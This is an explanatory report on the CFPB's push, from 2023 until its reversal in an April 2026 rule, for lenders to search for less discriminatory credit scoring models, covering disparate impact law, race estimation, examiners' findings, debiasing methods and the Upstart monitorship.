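# The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's push for less discriminatory credit models

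## How US law tested a credit model for discrimination

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US agency that examines lenders and writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. Between 2023 and January 2025, the Bureau told lenders to check whether their credit scoring models produced unequal outcomes by race and other protected traits, and to look for other models that would serve the same business purpose with smaller gaps. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). The Bureau based this demand on a reading of ECOA that federal regulators had held since 1977. It dropped that reading in an April 2026 rule, which is now being challenged in court.

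### From application to score

A credit scoring model is a formula or program that predicts how likely an applicant is to repay. The lender starts with past borrowers' applications and credit files (missed payments, debts, income, length of credit history) and records of whether they repaid. A statistical procedure finds the combination of these inputs that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The model then uses the same inputs to calculate a score for each new applicant. The lender approves applicants who score above a chosen cutoff, and often charges those just above it a higher interest rate than those far above it.

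Section 1002.6 of Regulation B, which implements ECOA, forbids lenders to consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction (CFPB, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). But leaving race out of a model does not make its outcomes equal, because the remaining inputs differ by race. Payment history is one such input, since households without savings often miss payments after a hospital bill or a lost job. In 2024, 71% of white adults and 43% of Black adults were likely to have $400 saved for an emergency, according to *Comments to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a nonprofit that advocates for low-income clients and opposed the 2026 rule. The NCLC also cites a July 2025 working paper that put the median credit score at 743 for white people and 604 for Black people. If a lender's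 applicants resembled those populations, more than half of the white applicants and fewer than half of the Black applicants would meet a cutoff of 680.

A score can predict risk accurately and still pass on an older inequality. The Philadelphia Fed (2012) observed that discrimination in the labor and housing markets may affect the factors lenders use, and that some of those factors nevertheless demonstrably affect risk. A separate worry is that several innocuous inputs may together act as a proxy for race.

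### Treatment and impact

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) recounts earlier testimony to Congress that some lenders refused single women mortgages unless a man co-signed. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under federal consumer credit law. Each of these characteristics is a "prohibited basis" under Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the regulation and was responsible for it until 2011, when the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, transferred that responsibility to the Bureau. The Bureau also gained the power to supervise lenders. In an examination, its staff review a lender's practices in confidence and can direct the lender to change them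 without bringing a public case.

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a prohibited basis, whether openly or through a proxy. A lender that demands more paperwork from a minority applicant than from a similar white applicant is doing it, and the official commentary to Regulation B, in the edition of the CFPB (2014), calls this illegal with or without a conscious intent to discriminate. A model with race as an input would be a plain case. So, on the face of the regulation, would a lender's attempt to close a gap by adding points to every Black applicant's score. (Age is an exception: a statistically sound model may use it, so long as it does not count against applicants of 62 or over.)

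Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a facially neutral policy to everyone alike, but the policy does unjustified harm to a protected group. According to the commentary, scoring systems were mostly safe from claims of disparate treatment because they treat applicants objectively, but their neutral factors could still be challenged for their effects.

The doctrine came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not keep diploma and test requirements that disproportionately shut out Black workers and had no demonstrated relation to the job. When Congress widened ECOA in 1976, the Senate committee named *Griggs* in its report as a guide to applying the act. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Board relied on that history in January 1977 when it added a footnote to Regulation B.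 The footnote stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" concept, as the Court had outlined it for employment, to apply to a creditor's determination of creditworthiness. The Bureau later moved the footnote into the main text with little change in wording, and it stayed there until the 2026 rule.

The commentary, which the Board first adopted in 1985, spelled out the test. ECOA and Regulation B "may prohibit" a practice that has a disproportionately negative impact on a prohibited basis, even if the lender has no intent to discriminate, unless the practice serves a legitimate business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means that produce a smaller disparity. The commentary's one example is an income floor for an overdraft line of credit, which could exclude women and minority applicants more often than others. The floor is likely permissible if the lender can demonstrate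 a relationship between it and creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

The CFPB (2012) reaffirmed all this in a bulletin soon after it took over, listing disparate impact, alongside overt discrimination and disparate treatment, as a way to prove a violation.

Courts apply the test in three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy produces a disparity. The lender then answers that the policy serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the policy fails if another policy would serve that need with a smaller disparity. According to Gillis, Meursault and Ustun in *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, courts and regulators gave this last step little attention for decades. There is also dispute over who must prove that an alternative exists.

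### Two measurements

Analysts usually start measuring disparity with the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the protected group divided by the approval rate of the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Employment lawyers use a rule of thumb, the 80% rule, that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. But Kumar and colleagues point out that higher courts generally expect a comparison among qualified applicants, so an analyst also needs to control for the factors that affect creditworthiness.

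Lenders commonly measure how well a model predicts by its AUC (the "area under the curve" on the graph used to compute it). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people, not on where the lender puts the cutoff or how much money a default costs.

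### Estimating race

Calculating the ratio requires knowing each applicant's race, which lenders mostly do not know outside mortgages. A separate disclosure law requires mortgage lenders to collect it, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about it for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. In 2003 the Federal Reserve Board kept that ban but made an exception for lenders testing themselves. Lenders very rarely use the exception, and one suggested reason is that they fear what the data would show.

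So analysts estimate. The Bureau's method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts from a census list of 151,671 surnames with the racial makeup of each. In the example in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), 73% of people named Smith report being non-Hispanic white, so any Smith starts with a 73% probability of being white. The address then moves that figure. For each racial group *r*, surname *s* and neighborhood *g*,

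P(*r* | *s*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*),

where the last factor is the share of the group's national adult population living in that neighborhood. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a surname is 75% white and 25% Black, and that a Black adult is five times as likely as a white adult to live in the neighborhood in question. The weights are 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for white and 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for Black, and the applicant's probability of being Black rises from 25% to 62.5%. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and neighborhood have nothing to do with each other.

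The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the reported race. The method sorted applicants well. When an applicant who reported being Black was randomly paired with one who did not, the first got the higher probability of being Black about 95% of the time. But the method somewhat overestimated the Black share of applicants, at 7.5% against 6.2% reported, probably because mortgage applicants are more likely to be white than the census population used for the estimates. Marc Elliott, lead author of the 2009 paper that introduced BISG, has said that it was meant for large groups and that guessing one person's race is inherently harder, according to a report relayed by Auto Finance News.

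The effects test depends on the gap between groups, and the error in that gap can be large when race is estimated. A common method splits each applicant, so that someone with a 60% probability of being Black counts as six-tenths of a Black applicant and four-tenths of a white one. Some white approvals then count toward the Black approval rate, and vice versa, which brings the two rates closer together. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites an analysis of small business loan applications in which this method gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when race was estimated from images. In the paper's own partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the Black/white adverse impact ratio was 10.6 percentage points. A different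 estimator with better-matched starting probabilities reduced it to 2.2.

The error doesn't always run in the same direction, which makes it hard to correct for. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared seven methods of estimating race on 267,212 pandemic relief loans to businesses whose owners had reported their race. Every method undercounted Black owners, the opposite of the Bureau's result for mortgages. Some methods understated racial gaps in borrowing from online lenders, others overstated them, and a few got the direction wrong.

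### An invented lender

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from white people and 1,000 from Black people. It uses model A, and someone has found a second model, B. Neither model uses race as an input. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 | 560 |
| Black applicants approved | 360 | 400 |
| Loans made | 960 | 960 |
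| Adverse impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.798 |

The first step is to show a disparity. Under model A, the lender approves 36% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60, far below the 80% mark. If the gap remains among similarly qualified applicants, this step looks easy to meet.

That calculation assumes the lender knows each applicant's race, but for car loans it has only names and addresses. Suppose these mark out 1,000 applicants as 80% likely to be Black and the other 1,000 as 20% likely, that both probabilities are right on average, and that within each race, name and address make no difference to approval. Model A then approves 408 people in the mostly Black group (0.8 × 360 + 0.2 × 600) and 552 in the other. Splitting each applicant between the races by probability gives estimated approval rates of 43.7% for Black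 applicants and 52.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.83, so a lender with a true ratio of 0.60 passes the 80% rule. The true Black and white rates, *b* and *w*, can still be recovered here by solving two equations (0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 0.408 and 0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 0.552), which is in essence what Fisher and colleagues propose. But this works only if the assumption about names and addresses holds, and it tends to fail for addresses in particular.

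The second step favors the lender, because Model A predicts default much better than chance and predicting default is one of a lender's most legitimate needs. The overdraft example in the commentary supports this conclusion. As of 2022, nobody had successfully challenged a credit score for disparate impact. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to regulators' generous view of business need and partly to lenders' credible argument that minority applicants get more credit under scoring than under other methods.

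With model B, the remaining alternative, the lender still makes 960 loans, but 40 more go to Black applicants and 40 fewer to white applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.71. The disparity is still large, but the third step only requires it to be smaller than model A's. Model B's AUC is 0.002 lower. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, it ranks about 798 correctly, compared with about 800 for model A.

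Whether model B still meets the lender's business need is open to argument. A lender could say that 798 is less than 800, and that the commentary referred to achieving the need "as well". A critic could point to the word "reasonably" in the same sentence, and add that such a small difference might vanish on another sample of borrowers. The AUC can't settle this, because much of it comes from pairs far from the cutoff, where the order doesn't change any decision. The lender's losses depend on how many of the 960 borrowers default, and two models this close in AUC could produce the same number of defaults or differ by enough to matter. The regulation didn't set a tolerance either. Gillis and colleagues list, among the points still needing guidance, whether an alternative must match the original model's accuracy or may be somewhat less accurate.

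## What the Bureau's examiners looked for, found and ordered

### How the demand hardened

On March 30, 2023, Patrice Ficklin, who ran the Bureau's fair lending office, told a conference in Washington that lenders had to search for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. American Banker's *CFPB should encourage the use of AI to reduce lending discrimination* describes this as the first public statement of the duty.

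The host was the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for fairer access to credit. NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders & FinTechs On Notice* quotes Ficklin calling rigorous searches "a critical component of fair lending compliance management" and worrying that firms sometimes skimped on them. Ficklin also wanted lenders to keep testing their models after launch, and to test the cutoffs and other rules they apply to the models' scores.

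Some lenders had argued that a model was lawful as long as all its inputs were related to creditworthiness. That argument addresses the second step of the effects test, business need, but not the third, whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. NCRC also wanted lenders to search for alternatives because they can test a model before using it on anyone, while borrowers can't see the model or its data and regulators tend to act after the harm has occurred.

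The Bureau's next annual report, *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, came out in June 2023 but covered 2022, the year before Ficklin spoke. In 2022 the Bureau began 32 fair lending examinations or targeted reviews, 146% more than in 2020, and used more data science in them to find violations in lenders' models. The corrective steps the report described addressed older concerns: redlining (avoiding minority neighborhoods), errors in mortgage data, and weak oversight of fair lending risk in general.

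According to the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024), released on June 26, the Bureau began 28 examinations or reviews in 2023. Its work on credit card lenders included checking whether they had searched for alternatives to their models. It directed lenders to document the specific business needs their models served, to test the models for disparities, and to set up a process for considering "a range of less discriminatory models". Oxford Law Blogs (2024) noted the following month that no earlier annual report had discussed such alternatives.

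The June report, a formal report to Congress, already contained nearly the same expectation as a comment the Bureau sent to the Treasury on August 12, 2024, in reply to a request for information about AI in finance. The comment cites the report. The American Fintech Council's *Comment Letter to Treasury on RFI* (2024), which a trade group for online lenders and their partners sent one day after the Bureau's comment, also cites it. Some lawyers still date the official position later than the June report. In *The FinReg Frontier*, Willis (2025), a lawyer in the consumer finance industry, dates it to the August comment.

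In its August comment, the CFPB went further than Ficklin, who had spoken of searching for alternatives. It wrote of "searches for and implementation of" them, by manual or automated techniques, and told the Treasury that its own teams would "continue to explore" automated tools for producing alternatives to lenders' models.

The CFPB published the results of that exploration on January 17, 2025, the Friday before the change of administration. They appeared in a special issue of *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the Bureau's periodic digest of its examiners' findings.

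### The credit card examinations

The examiners first analyzed whom the card lenders approved and what they charged, and found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Some of the lenders' scoring models contributed to disparities across several card products, especially for Black applicants. The analysis also suggested that part of the gap came from how the lenders had built or used the models, and not only from differences in applicants' finances. If so, a lender could narrow the gap by building the model differently.

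To find out, the examiners rebuilt the models using open-source debiasing tools, which adjust a model to reduce disparities. They held constant the lender's credit strategy, its machine learning algorithm and its "external configuration variables". The Bureau defined none of these terms. The credit strategy is presumably the lender's policy on whom to lend to and what terms to offer, and the configuration variables are probably settings the lender chooses before the algorithm starts learning.

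Holding these constant made the comparison harder for a lender to dismiss. If the examiners had switched to another algorithm or assumed a greater appetite for risk, the lender could have answered that the alternative suited a different business. But holding them constant also made the search narrower than one the lender could run itself, so a less discriminatory alternative may have existed even where the examiners found none.

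For most of the models they reviewed, the examiners found "potential" alternatives that "appeared able to meaningfully reduce disparities" with "comparable" predictive performance, which could mean equal or slightly worse. This is the strongest evidence the Bureau published that its demand was practical, though it is cautiously worded.

The examiners also looked at the lenders' own testing. They concluded that the lenders had not searched adequately for alternatives when building and monitoring their models, and that their testing tools were too weak for the size and sophistication of their lending. The CFPB then gave the lenders a series of directions:

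- Test the scoring models for disparities on a prohibited basis.
- Where a test reveals a disparity, document the specific business needs the model serves.
- Set and document the standards or benchmarks for judging whether the model serves each need, and document how the lender weighs the disparity against those needs.
- Develop a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models, for example ones that automated testing generates. The search method should match the complexity of the model.
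- Document whether each alternative could reasonably meet the business needs with a smaller disparity, including its effect on accuracy if accuracy is one of those needs.
- Document the development and testing of alternatives, their adoption "when appropriate", and the reasons for choosing the model the lender ends up using.

These directions mostly require paperwork, but they would have put the invented lender of the previous section in an awkward position. That lender uses model A and knows of model B, which has a smaller disparity and an AUC 0.002 lower. It would first have to document that it needs to predict default and how much predictive power it needs. If it decided that it could tolerate an AUC loss of 0.005, model B would meet that standard, and the lender would have to explain in writing why it still used model A. If it set the limit at 0.001, it could reject model B. The Bureau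 published nothing that shows whether an examiner would have accepted the 0.001 limit.

The Bureau was also ambiguous about whether a lender had to adopt a better model once it found one. In the introduction to the January issue, it wrote that examiners had directed lenders to consider less discriminatory models "where appropriate, and implement them". But in its detailed account of the card examinations, the examiners directed the lenders to search for alternatives and did not order them to adopt the models the examiners had built. By January 2025 the lenders had begun to develop search processes, but the Bureau did not report that any had replaced a model.

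### The missing numbers

The Bureau did not name the lenders because examinations are confidential. It also withheld the number of models, the size of the disparities before and after the rebuilding, the accuracy lost, and the names of the debiasing tools. The number of lenders is uncertain too, because the Bureau protected their anonymity by writing "institutions" in the plural throughout and warned that a finding might concern only one.

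So "most" could mean two models out of three or forty out of fifty. A "meaningful" reduction could mean a rise in the adverse impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.62 or from 0.60 to 0.75. The Bureau left out lenders' names to preserve anonymity, but it could have given a range of ratios across several lenders without identifying any of them.

The examiners presumably had to estimate card applicants' race, but the Bureau did not explain how they did so or how much error the estimates carried. It also did not disclose whether the examiners tested the rebuilt models on applicants whose records they had not used to rebuild them. This matters because a model can look accurate on the data used to build it and do worse on new applicants.

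The June 2024 and January 2025 documents may partly describe the same examinations, so it would also be a mistake to count them as two separate sets of findings. Several of the directions are almost identical in both, and credit card models were already a priority in 2023. Willis recalls further examinations throughout 2024, some of them unfinished when the administration changed.

The result is still plausible, since it was reported by government staff with access to lenders' actual models, which outside researchers seldom get. But outsiders can't check it or use it to estimate how many more Black or Hispanic applicants would have received a card.

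### The auto lenders

The examinations of auto lenders focused mainly on the models' inputs. Some models used more than a thousand, including many that lenders have not traditionally used in credit scoring. Willis puts the number in some models at 1,500 or more and explains that many are slight variations on one another, such as the number of credit inquiries in the last three days, week and month.

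With so many inputs, it is hard to tell whether any of them, alone or in combination, acts as a proxy for a prohibited basis. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 possible pairs, plus larger combinations. The examiners found that the lenders lacked an adequate process for reviewing even individual inputs before putting them into a model.

The lenders had identified the inputs that best predicted applicants' prohibited characteristics but, according to the CFPB, lacked evidence of a clear business justification for using them. They kept any input that their analysis showed improved accuracy, without asking how much it helped or whether another input could help as much with a smaller disparity. Under such a rule, an input that raised the AUC by 0.0001 would stay in the model even if it noticeably widened the gap in approvals.

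The examiners' directions covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The examiners told the lenders to review how each input related to creditworthiness and whether it could serve as a proxy before using it, and to look for less discriminatory alternatives to the models as a whole. The lenders sent in revised policies, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. In the same examinations, the examiners also checked compliance with a separate duty to give rejected applicants accurate reasons.

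The evidence on auto lenders is weaker than that on credit card lenders. The examinations show that these auto lenders had not looked properly for alternatives, but they don't show that any existed, because the Bureau did not report that its staff had rebuilt any auto lender's model.

### Directions and violations

None of these directions was a finding that a lender's scoring model had broken the law. The January issue describes disparities, risks and weak compliance systems, and it presents the search for alternatives as a way to address "the risk of unlawful discrimination". The examiners had evidence relevant to the first and third steps of the effects test, but they were telling lenders to document the second, the lender's business need.

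The Bureau used plainer language when it thought it had found a violation. In its account of 2023, the Bureau said it had directed mortgage lenders to "correct violations relating to redlining", in some cases by paying for measures to increase lending in areas they had neglected. In the same passage, it said it had told lenders with scoring models to "enhance" their compliance systems.

The Bureau's public cases that year also weren't about whether a lender had searched for a fairer model. In November 2023 it ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million in fines and compensation because employees had singled out credit card applicants with surnames ending in "-ian" and "-yan", which they associated with Armenian Americans. In December it joined the Justice Department in suing Colony Ridge, a Texas land developer, for allegedly targeting Hispanic buyers with predatory loans.

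The Bureau must also refer a lender to the Justice Department when it has reason to believe the lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination. Its 18 referrals in 2023 included race and national origin discrimination in credit cards, but the Bureau mentioned no scoring model in its brief descriptions of them. Willis, who followed the examinations from the industry's side, says the work on less discriminatory alternatives remained entirely supervisory up to the inauguration and never looked likely to lead to enforcement.

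Lenders were not free to ignore the directions. The Bureau issued them through formal notices and agreements and followed up to see whether lenders had complied. But because the examinations were confidential and led to no public case on this point, they produced no court ruling on whether ECOA required the search. Writing for the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade group for consumer lenders, Winslow (2025) asked the Bureau in *Clear Rules of the Road* to create an independent appeals process inside the agency, to give lenders a better way to contest what examiners told them.

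### Rules by speech and examination

The industry's larger complaint was about how the Bureau announced what it wanted. Federal agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and take comments before imposing a new obligation, but the Bureau never did this for less discriminatory alternatives. Willis calls Ficklin's panel remarks "not a very official way" to announce an expectation, and adds that the industry had not previously thought of the search for alternatives as a required part of fair lending testing, although it corresponds to the third step of the legal test.

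Trade groups made the same complaint about the Bureau in general. In a statement for a November 2023 Senate hearing, the Consumer Bankers Association (2024) objected to new requirements that arrived through advisory opinions and press statements. On January 10, a week before the special issue came out, AFSA (2025) wrote to the Bureau that an earlier issue on auto finance was too vague for lenders to act on. In February, Winslow asked the Bureau to state that the digest was informative and not binding. These letters do not single out the search for alternatives, but the same complaint applies to the January issue, which contains detailed expectations and no figure that a lender could use to check its own model.

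Lenders therefore had to work out the standard from other evidence, such as the questions examiners asked. According to Willis, as reported in Dodd Frank Update, examiners asked whether the lender had removed problem variables, documented the business justification for the model, tested it for fair lending, and done anything to find less discriminatory alternatives. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) cites a study by the research group FinRegLab, which found that firms relied on their own judgment because no written standard specified when to search for alternatives. Consumer advocates and the American Fintech Council both wanted written guidance.

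The Bureau answered that the law already applied. In its comment to the Treasury, it quoted its director, Rohit Chopra, as saying that there is no "fancy new technology" exception to existing laws. It noted that courts in other fields had treated a firm's decision to use an algorithm as a policy that can be challenged under civil rights law, and argued that the same reasoning applies under ECOA. It added that firms should not use a technology if they cannot use it lawfully.

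The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm blog, wrote that to its knowledge nobody in the industry had claimed such an exception. It still considered the January issue the Bureau's clearest directive so far, and advised lenders to search for alternatives and keep thorough records. Lenders lacked a way to tell when a search was good enough and how much accuracy they had to give up for a smaller disparity.

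The Bureau had some reason to avoid setting a numerical cutoff for calling two models comparable, since the same small loss in AUC can cost one lender much more than another. But it could have published worked examples or the benchmarks its own examiners used.

In August 2024, Welch and Levi's *CFPB Comments on AI Offer Insights for Consumer Finance Industry* noted that the Bureau's comment to the Treasury also did not address whether debiasing might itself increase the risk of disparate treatment, if the tool uses race or another prohibited basis while developing the model. Five months later the Bureau reported that its examiners had used debiasing tools on lenders' models, and again did not address the question.

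## How lenders and researchers search for a less discriminatory model

### Why alternatives are likely to exist

For most of the credit card models they rebuilt, the Bureau's examiners found versions with smaller disparities and comparable accuracy. Such versions can exist because the same loan records usually support many good models. Two models can each be right about 800 of 1,000 past borrowers and wrong about a different 200. If the second model's mistakes fall less heavily on Black borrowers, a lender can use it to approve more Black applicants with no loss of accuracy. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where many models predict about equally well but lead to different decisions for individuals and groups.

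Some of the differences between models come from chance, such as which past borrowers a model learns from. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. For a given dataset and type of model, the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points from lowest to highest, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. Each model learned from at most 3,000 people, and the spread would probably be narrower with a large lender's data. Still, a lender that chooses a model for accuracy alone leaves the disparity more or less to chance, so a model with a smaller disparity is probably available. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude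 that lenders do not always have to trade accuracy for fairness.

### Ways to search

The traditional method is to change the model's inputs. In a drop-one analysis, the lender removes one input, retrains the model, and records the accuracy and the disparity, then puts the input back and repeats the process with the next. An input is a candidate for removal if it increases the disparity a lot but improves accuracy only a little. The lender can also replace one input with another. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, give the example of gross income, which can disadvantage elderly applicants because it ignores differences in tax rates. A measure that accounts for the higher value of untaxed income would serve the same purpose with less harm.

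Drop-one analysis suits small models. When a model has many near-duplicate inputs, as the auto lenders' models do, removing one changes little because the others carry nearly the same information. The lender would have to remove combinations of inputs, and there are too many to try them all.

Lenders can also vary the settings they fix before training, such as how many decision trees a model combines and how deep each can grow. They already do this to improve accuracy. To search for a less discriminatory model, they also record each version's disparity, discard versions that fall below an accuracy floor, and choose the remaining one with the smallest disparity. They use data on race only after training, to compare the finished models.

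A fairness penalty puts the disparity into the training itself. Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal weights θ to make the prediction loss *L*, a measure of its errors, as small as possible. With a penalty, the program minimizes

*L*(θ) + λ*D*(θ),

where *D* is the disparity and λ is a weight that the lender chooses. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the program accepts more prediction error for a smaller disparity. At a very high λ, it can do best by giving everyone the same score, which closes the gap and makes the model useless.

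The invented lender's two models show how the weight λ works. Take 1 − AUC as the loss, which is 0.200 for model A and 0.202 for model B, and the difference in approval rates as the disparity, which is 0.24 for A and 0.16 for B. The total, which is the loss plus λ times the disparity, is the same for both models at λ = 0.025. Model A has the lower total below that weight, and model B has the lower total above it. A lender can train models at many values of λ and compare the results, but it still has to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth, because the mathematics doesn't determine λ.

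Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. In a common version, the second model predicts each applicant's race from the first model's scores, and training penalizes the first model when those predictions are accurate. The finished credit model doesn't take race as an input under either method, but its training used race, and lawyers disagree about whether that is itself unlawful.

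### Proving that no alternative exists

With any of these methods, a lender that finds nothing may simply have searched badly. Gillis and colleagues developed a method that can also prove there was nothing to find, at least among linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total reaches a cutoff. It looks for the model with the smallest disparity that meets two conditions:

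- It refuses no larger a share of the applicants who would repay than the lender's current model does.
- It approves no larger a share of the applicants who would default.

These conditions are stricter than requiring equal accuracy. A model could keep its overall accuracy by refusing fewer borrowers who would repay and approving more who would default, which might cost the lender money. The user can loosen either condition by a chosen amount.

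Most debiasing tools replace counts of people with smooth approximations that a computer can minimize quickly. This method keeps the exact counts and uses an optimization solver, which rules out whole ranges of weights at a time. The solver tracks the smallest disparity it has found and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model on the same data. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that no linear model has a smaller disparity than the one it found. If the lower bound is close to the current model's disparity, the lender has evidence that no linear model would do much better.

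The researchers tested the method on three public datasets: 10,459 records of home equity credit lines, 1,000 German loan records, and 32,561 records for predicting income. They measured disparity as the difference between groups in the share of good applicants refused. They compared men and women in the German and income data, and people with short and long credit files in the home equity data. They ran 18 audits, testing each dataset with two types of original model under three lending conditions, including tighter credit and a lower repayment rate. The solver found an alternative in all 18 and proved that it was the best possible linear model in 14, often within minutes.

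On applicants whose data the solver had not used, the disparity still fell in 15 of the 18 audits, but the alternatives often no longer met the two conditions. The table gives two examples, both with logistic regression (a standard linear method) as the original model. Each cell gives the original model's figure, then the alternative's.

| | Disparity | Good applicants refused | Defaulters approved |
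|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, search data | 13.9% → 3.3% | 52.3% → 50.9% | 9.6% → 8.6% |
| Home equity, new data | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German loans, search data | 12.3% → 0.0% | 36.2% → 0.0% | 30.5% → 28.8% |
| German loans, new data | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |

The home equity result is encouraging because most of the improvement remained on new data and both error rates rose by only about a point. The alternative model for the German data looked nearly perfect on the 200 people used in the search, but on new data it approved almost twice as many defaulters as the original. Across the two credit datasets, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters on new data in all 12 audits. In 10 of them it also refused fewer good applicants, so it was partly just more lenient.

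Gillis and colleagues treat a less discriminatory alternative as a reason for the lender to rework its model, not as a replacement to adopt unchanged. A proof that no such alternative exists covers only linear models that use the given inputs, and a lender could choose a measure of disparity that makes its own model look like the least discriminatory one available.

### The Upstart monitorship

Outsiders have rarely been able to try such a search on a commercial model. One exception involves Upstart, an online platform whose models help banks and investors approve and price consumer loans. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that lenders' use of education data led to borrowers from minority-serving colleges being charged more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the center and the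 NAACP Legal Defense Fund to open its model to an independent monitor, a civil rights law firm.

The monitor searched for a less discriminatory model when a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the 80% rule. In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, the ratio was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. The monitor then tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, retuned the model's settings, and found what would "likely have been a viable" alternative with a smaller disparity for Black applicants. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended using the search method on future versions instead of adopting that alternative.

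The monitor found no good evidence that any single input acted as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though its tests could not detect proxies that arise when the model combines inputs. It also found no price disparity above its threshold.

Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but not its rule for how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), describes the deadlock. The monitor estimated the current model's likely range of performance and counted any alternative within that range as comparable. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly.

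Suppose, hypothetically, that the current model's AUC is 0.800, give or take 0.010, and the alternative's is 0.795. The monitor would accept the alternative because 0.795 is within that range. But when both models score the same borrowers, chance variation in the sample affects them similarly, so the margin of error on the difference between their AUCs might be only 0.002. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is worse because the difference of 0.005 exceeds that margin.

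Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another. But, as the monitor argued, a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed, with direct gains for Upstart but effects on its lenders and investors that might hurt it indirectly. The monitor found a potential alternative "essentially indistinguishable" from the current model at predicting default alone. The loss of accuracy apparently came from Upstart's other target, early repayment, which matters to investors because it cuts the interest they collect. Upstart replied that its business depends on giving them the most accurate predictions possible.

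Upstart also built its own adversarial debiasing method, which the monitor did not validate. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use the method to reduce disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. It planned to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

### What past data cannot settle

The German loan result illustrates a general problem. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, some rule will always have perfect accuracy on one set of applicants and zero disparity on another. The rule could approve exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and then approve every later applicant. No court would accept this as a credit policy, but it passes a test that measures accuracy on the old data and disparity on the new data. No sharp line separates such a rule from an ordinary flexible model that has memorized its training data.

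Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on records they have set aside. In a lawsuit there may be no such records left, because the plaintiff can build the alternative after seeing all the data. New outcomes don't help much either, because loans take years to repay and nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that one can "reasonably" project to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory on future applicants. A court would have to consider how complicated the model is, since a complicated model can fit old data closely and fail on new data.

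The definition must also account for hindsight. Suppose a lender picks arbitrarily between two models that look identical, and a year of applications then shows that the rejected model would have had a smaller gap. A plaintiff could present that model as proof of discrimination, although the lender had no way of knowing. Judging the lender only on the data it had at the time avoids this unfairness, but the later data is the better guide to which model to use from now on.

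Lenders might also object that equal approval rates are mathematically impossible without a loss of accuracy when the groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues show that this is true only for extremely accurate models. They score a model by *U*, the share of repayers it approves minus *c* times the share of defaulters it approves, where *c* reflects the cost of a bad loan. An equally good rule with no disparity exists unless *U* exceeds

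*U*\* = 1 − min[*n*₁/*n*₊, *c* *n*₂/*n*₋] × (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

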